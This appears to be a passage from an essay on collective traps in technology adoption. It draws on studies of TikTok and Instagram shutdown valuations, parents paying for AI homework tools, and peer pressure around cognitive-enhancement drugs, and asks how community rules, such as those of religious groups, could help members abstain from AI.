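Many students were therefore in a collective trap. They used a product because others did, though they would have preferred that nobody had it. The result is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, whose median user would still have needed to be paid about $10 to accept a shutdown.

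The results for non-users are the most relevant to communities that refuse a technology. Students who weren't on TikTok would have paid $65 on average for other students to leave it, so staying off the app had not protected them from its effects. The Instagram figure for non-users is much less reliable because it comes from only 25 people.

### One student's choice

Take a student whose answers match the TikTok averages, and give four weeks in which nobody has TikTok a value of zero. Her four possible situations are then worth roughly this much to her:

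| | Everyone else uses TikTok | Everyone else has quit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She uses it | −$24 | $39 |
| She doesn't use it | −$79 | $0 |

She would pay $24 for everyone to quit, so using TikTok alongside everyone else is worth −$24 to her, compared with nobody using it. She would need $55 to quit alone, so being the only one without it is worth $55 less, or −$79. She keeps using TikTok because −$24 is better than −$79.

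The right-hand column is rougher because it assumes that everyone with an offer to quit would accept it. Even then she would want $39 to stay off TikTok. She might enjoy being one of the few people on campus who still see the latest trends. She is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, but when everyone uses it she is worse off than if nobody did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and she can be in one without being addicted, careless or mistaken.

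Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on an app they wished didn't exist. Among these users, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned it, though a third of those on TikTok also mentioned addiction. General dislike of technology companies explains less, because when Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, users on average wanted to keep them, and only 5% preferred a world without them.

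Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for a four-week shutdown on their campus, only 33% said they would rather live in a world without TikTok. Some may have wanted a shared break from the app more than its permanent removal. Only about half the users who began the surveys agreed to take part in the paid experiment, and the mass break never happened because the researchers didn't recruit enough students. Instagram and map users had put the chance of reaching the recruitment target at about 45%, so they didn't treat the choice as purely hypothetical.

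A technology's early users are less likely to be in such a trap. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who join a small platform usually like it, since they would lose little by staying away. As the platform grows, a larger share of new users join to avoid being left out. If AI spreads in the same way, the last groups to adopt it may be the ones that benefit least from its existence.

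Companies can also profit by making life worse for people who refuse their products. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so that everyone in a conversation can see who doesn't own an iPhone.

### Parents and AI for homework

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) applied part of this method to AI. Its two main experiments covered 1,992 parents of teenagers, mostly in the United States, with some in Britain and Canada. Parents named the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. They gave separate prices for when 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in 100 then received either the subscription or money, depending on their answers.

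Parents would pay $1.83 more for every additional 10 percentage points of teenagers using AI. *AI for homework* (2026), an announcement from ECONtribute, the research centre of one of the economists, reports that the amount parents would pay rises by about $11, or more than 60%, when the share of teenagers using AI goes from 20% to 80%. This is a much stronger response to other people's choices than Meyer and colleagues found for embryo screening.

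These figures imply that parents would pay about $18 for a subscription if 20% of other teenagers used AI and $29 if 80% did. Extending the same straight line to zero suggests they would still pay about $14 if no other teenager used AI. Peer pressure would then account for about half of what parents would pay at 80%, and other reasons for wanting the product would account for the rest.

In the main experiment, the researchers told about half the parents that high-school students who had practised with AI later scored nearly 20% lower on tests without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills but would pay almost exactly as much for the subscription. However, 57% of them said they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. A parent could reasonably be willing to pay and still prefer a ban, since the subscription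 helps one child keep up with students who use AI, and a ban would remove that pressure.

The parents were more likely responding to social pressure than taking other families' use as a sign that AI works well. In follow-up experiments, higher use by other teenagers had no clear effect on how good parents thought AI was or on their support for a ban.

Unlike the students, the parents never had to put a price on a ban. Answering yes to a survey question costs nothing, so the 57% may include many who would not give up $5 for a ban. Most parents who heard nothing about the risk did not want one.

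### Drugs that classmates take

Researchers study adoption with vignettes, short descriptions of an imaginary situation with details that vary at random, because it would be unethical to give a drug to half a university to see whether the other half follows. Sattler, Forlini and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 1,700 students at four German universities for *Impact of Contextual Factors and Substance Characteristics on Perspectives toward Cognitive Enhancement*. Each participant read about a student with an important exam coming up who learns of a drug that improves academic performance. The researchers varied how risky the drug was, whether the university banned it, and whether none, half or all of the student's classmates took such drugs.

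Nearly 63% said that in this situation they would not take the drug under any circumstances. Willingness was lowest if no classmates took such drugs, higher if half did and highest if all did. The most tempting combination was a mild over-the-counter drug that all the classmates took, at a university with no rule against it, for a student near the bottom of the class. Even then, predicted willingness was only 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 9.

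A university ban reduced students' willingness to use cognitive enhancement drugs, and adding a penalty made no clear difference. *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use cognitive enhancement drugs* (Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues, 2014), a larger German survey, found that strong disapproval from the people around a student also reduced it. A church can both forbid a drug and disapprove of it, usually more forcefully than a university can.

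People may not notice or admit to such pressure. In *Cognitive enhancing supplements and medications in United States Resident Physicians*, a survey of doctors in training, most respondents feared being left behind professionally, but most also denied feeling pressure to take enhancers because colleagues did. Their denials could be accurate. In the German experiments, researchers could detect classmates' influence without asking anyone to admit to it, but only in an imaginary exam.

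### Thoughts of God and advice from machines

Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* that, in eight experiments with 2,462 participants, people prompted to think about God were more willing than others to consider an AI's recommendations, on matters from food to investments. These results suggest that religion doesn't make people wary of AI in general, even though religious Americans are less willing than others to accept brain implants. The researchers proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, which weakens their usual preference for human advice.

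Experiments that rely on brief reminders of religion have a mixed record. In one famous experiment, religious words made people more generous, but Gomes and McCullough (2015) repeated it with a much larger sample and found no effect. That doesn't refute the AI result, but it is a reason to wait for independent replications.

Even if the effect is real, it may tell us little about religious communities, because a passing thought of God is very different from belonging to a church that has a rule about AI. The kind of advice matters too. A believer might let an AI choose a film but not explain scripture. Jackson and colleagues (2023) had visitors to a Taoist temple in Singapore hear a sermon from either a robot or a person, and the visitors found the robot less credible.

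### When everyone in a community abstains

A rule can free people from a collective trap. If a community keeps all its members off TikTok, the student in the example moves from −$24 to $0. Staying off also becomes easier, since she would need a payment of $39 instead of $55 to do it.

That is a drop of only 29%, and the drop for Instagram was 21%. A firm rule might reduce the cost further, because participants in the experiment could expect some students to turn down the offer to quit. Many of their friends were also outside the experiment. Students estimated that only 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow college students.

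When people give up a technology together, the alternatives to it may also improve. BFI's *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025) describes a survey experiment with 900 young TikTok users in January 2025, when the United States was about to ban the app. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues found that people valued other social apps much more if everyone lost TikTok than if they alone gave it up. Visits and church suppers might likewise become more enjoyable if nobody stayed home to use a chatbot.

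Even a good rule needs enforcement, because the student would gain $39 by secretly going back to TikTok while everyone else stayed off. If the community would catch her half the time, the penalty would have to be worse for her than losing $78. Losing a place at a religious school would easily be enough. Devices like the Amish black-box phone, which is bulky and shared, make cheating easier to notice. An agreement with no penalty could work only if most members cared about keeping their word.

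Such penalties make it hard to tell whether members who obey a rule against AI support it, just as it is hard to tell whether people who use AI want it. A member might avoid AI for fear of losing her friends but vote to allow it in a secret ballot. Researchers could ask members of a strict community how much they would pay to keep a rule for everyone, and how much to lift it.

### When the rivals live somewhere else

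A community's rule removes only the pressure that its members put on one another. This helps a great deal if the main harm of abstaining is exclusion from a circle of friends who all belong to the same church, but very little if the harm is losing customers or college places to outsiders.

Suppose 80% of a state's 100,000 teenagers use AI, and a school with 1,000 students bans it completely. The share of users in the state falls to 79.2%. If parents worry equally about every teenager in the state, their answers suggest that the amount they would pay for AI falls by about 15 cents. A statewide ban could cut it by about $15, but the state's teenagers would still compete with those from elsewhere. A school ban would work better if parents mostly compared their children with classmates.

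Likewise, a rule against AI would stop a settlement's furniture makers from using it to undercut one another, but the town's factories could still undercut them all.

A superhuman AI could also make abstaining cost far more than it did in any of these experiments. If it doubled the income of a household that earned $60,000 a year, refusing it would cost $5,000 a month, about 90 times what the average student wanted for four weeks without TikTok. A penalty strong enough to keep people off social media might not keep them from using such an AI. But money doesn't decide every case. Some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions even when they may die without them, a greater loss than anyone faced in these experiments.
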